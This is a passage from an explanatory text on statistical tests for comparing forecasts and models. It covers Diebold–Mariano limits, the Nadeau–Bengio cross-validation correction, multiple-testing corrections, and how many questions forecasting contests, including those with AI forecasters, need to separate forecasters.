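3. The correction multiplies this by 0.81, which gives 1.43 and p = 0.20.

According to *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), the test works with any strictly proper score but requires the differences to have the same average, variance and pattern of correlation throughout. The review warns that electricity forecasts may violate this condition, because forecasters predict all 24 hours of the next day at once from the same information. In whole-run forecasts, the model likewise predicts every period before the game starts, so the horizon grows with each period and no single value of h fits.

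In short series, the estimated variance $\hat\omega^2$ can also be negative, and the statistic then doesn't exist. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, and more than 40 per cent of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which automatically makes the difference significant in a two-sided test. A test by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, which estimates the variance differently, performed best of the alternatives that Harvey and colleagues tried. The games in the cooperation study have about seven periods each, so averaging by game is safer than running a Diebold–Mariano test within each one.

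The Diebold–Mariano test can also be unreliable on long series. Coroneo and Iacone found that it can miss real differences and detect ones that don't exist. It loses power as the dependence between periods grows, and beyond a certain point it has none.

Even 966 daily forecasts may be too few to detect a difference between two methods. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with a naive forecast that tomorrow's stock index will equal today's. The naive forecast had the lower error both times, but the test statistics, 1.35 and 1.15, were too small to be significant. The paper attributes this to a lack of power and does not conclude that the methods are equally good.

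*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) accepts a plain comparison of errors as a practical guide if the forecasters made their predictions before the outcomes and report every comparison they made. That is reasonable for someone who has to pick a model today, since the one with the better record is still the better choice, but a claim that one model is superior needs a statistical test.

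Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, warns that he and Mariano meant their test for comparing forecasts, not models. The test treats each forecast as a fixed list of numbers, so it ignores how a model's predictions would change if the model were fitted to different data. For comparing models, Diebold recommends simpler methods that use the full sample instead of holding part of it back.

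Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had little success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because such data are scarce. The test's popularity doesn't resolve the statistical objection, but there is a good reason to hold out data when modelling human choice. Nay and Vorobeychik wanted to predict play in games with new rules, and a full-sample comparison can show only which model better describes the games already played.

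### Training sets that share most of their games

In leave-one-out cross-validation with 30 games, any two training sets share 28 of their 29 games. An unusual game that distorts a model's parameters does so in 29 of the 30 fits. The 30 differences in score may therefore be correlated. An ordinary t-test cannot detect this, because a shared error shifts the average of the differences without increasing their spread.

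Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. Suppose J differences each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{J}+\rho\right),$$

while the sample variance S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). To estimate the variance of the average, we should therefore multiply S² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), not just by 1/J. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of the data used for testing, which gives

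$$S^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

With one test game and 29 training games, the factor is 1/30 + 1/29, about twice the usual 1/30, so the standard error is 1.43 times as large. A correlation of only 1/30 doubles the variance because it affects every pair of differences.

If the published p-values are one-sided, as the description of the tests suggests, the correction changes them as follows:

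| Full model's advantage | Published p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, later periods, over dynamic-only | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Log-likelihood, later periods, over dynamic-only | Below 0.001 | Below about 0.012 |
| Accuracy, first period, over static-only | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood, first period, over static-only | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The evidence for better accuracy in later periods becomes weak, while the evidence for a better log-likelihood remains fairly strong.

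These corrected values are only a rough check, because Nadeau and Bengio designed the method for repeated random splits, where the same case can appear in several test sets. If each test set contains a fraction f of the data, two random test sets have on average a fraction f of their cases in common, which explains the choice of ρ. In leave-one-out cross-validation, test sets never overlap, so any correlation comes from the training sets and could be smaller or larger than 1/30. No exact correction is available. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data.

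When the splits are random, the correction is still better than ignoring the problem. A summary of the working-paper version of *Inference for the Generalization Error* reports that in simulations the corrected tests had good power and did not find too many false differences, unlike other tests then available. The comparison included the tests Thomas Dietterich examined in 1998. The correction is also easy to use. In *PairedStatsCorrected*, part of the machine-learning software Weka, the user sets only a significance level and the ratio of test to training data.

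Using fewer folds reduces the overlap. With K equal folds, two training sets share a fraction (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their data, which is 97 per cent for thirty folds, 75 per cent for five and zero for two. But with two folds each model learns from only fifteen games. Nay and Vorobeychik repeated their whole-run analysis with between two and thirty folds, and the full model consistently beat fEWA and the baseline except with two folds. So its lead over those two doesn't depend on leaving out one game at a time, but this doesn't settle the closer comparison with the dynamic-only model.

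### Many models and scores at once

The cooperation study reports twelve tests, four on single choices and eight on squared errors (two for each of the four competitors). If the models were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The tests share data, so the actual chance is probably lower, but it is well above 5 per cent.

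The Bonferroni correction for twelve tests lowers the threshold to 0.0042. The published log-likelihood result for later periods (p < 0.001) passes, but the accuracy result (p = 0.03) does not. We can't tell whether the log-likelihood result would still pass after also correcting for overlapping training data, because we don't know its exact p-value.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For the four tests on single choices, the log-likelihood p-value (below 0.001) is below the first threshold of 0.0125, but the accuracy p-value (0.03) is above the second threshold of 0.0167.

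The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. A researcher who chose the main score and the rival model in advance needs no correction for that test, but one who picks the winner afterwards must correct for all the comparisons tried. If twenty equally good models have independent noise in their scores, the top-scoring model will on average appear 1.9 standard errors better than it really is.

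*Forecasting* (2020) describes a test that accounts for this search, which Halbert White proposed in 2000 and Peter Hansen modified in 2005. It checks whether the best of many models beats a chosen benchmark by more than we would expect by chance after trying them all. For comparisons without a benchmark, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the *model confidence set*. This procedure tests whether all the models are equally good, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats until it finds no significant difference among those left. The result may be a set of several models, which often reflects the evidence better than a single winner.

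### How many questions a forecasting contest needs

Forecasting contests have the same problem as comparisons of choice models, and recent work on them shows how much data it takes to rank forecasters. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off, on questions whose true probability is one half. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16 per cent chance of getting a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is about 2 per cent.

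MacKay calculates that for two ordinary forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.10, a gap in Brier score over 100 questions becomes convincing at about 0.02. His winning margin in the football tournament was 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. He estimates that the leading forecasters' ranks were uncertain by three to five places either way.

AI forecasters need longer contests because their advantages are small. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's estimate of about 350 questions for an advantage of 0.02, with forecasts typically 0.15 away from the market price, is one of a series:

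| True advantage in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a contest of about 350 questions in which three artificial forecasters had information that the market lacked. All three beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was statistically significant.

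Real contests produce gaps of this size. In Yang and colleagues' data up to October 2025, the best language model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184 and the betting market 0.187, each with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.006. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, detecting a true advantage of 0.003 would take about 15,000 independent questions, or 7,000 if the forecasts typically differ by only 0.10. The contest's 72,136 questions covered only 1,367 events. Yang and colleagues also ranked 23 models. If all the models were equally good, about 13 of the 253 possible pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 per cent level.

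The sample sizes in the table assume independent questions. Suppose that MacKay's 400 questions came in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.5 between the score differences within a group. The design effect would be 5.5, so the 400 questions would give about as much information as 73 independent ones. The chance that the forecaster who is always 10 points off beats the one who knows the true probabilities would then rise from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.
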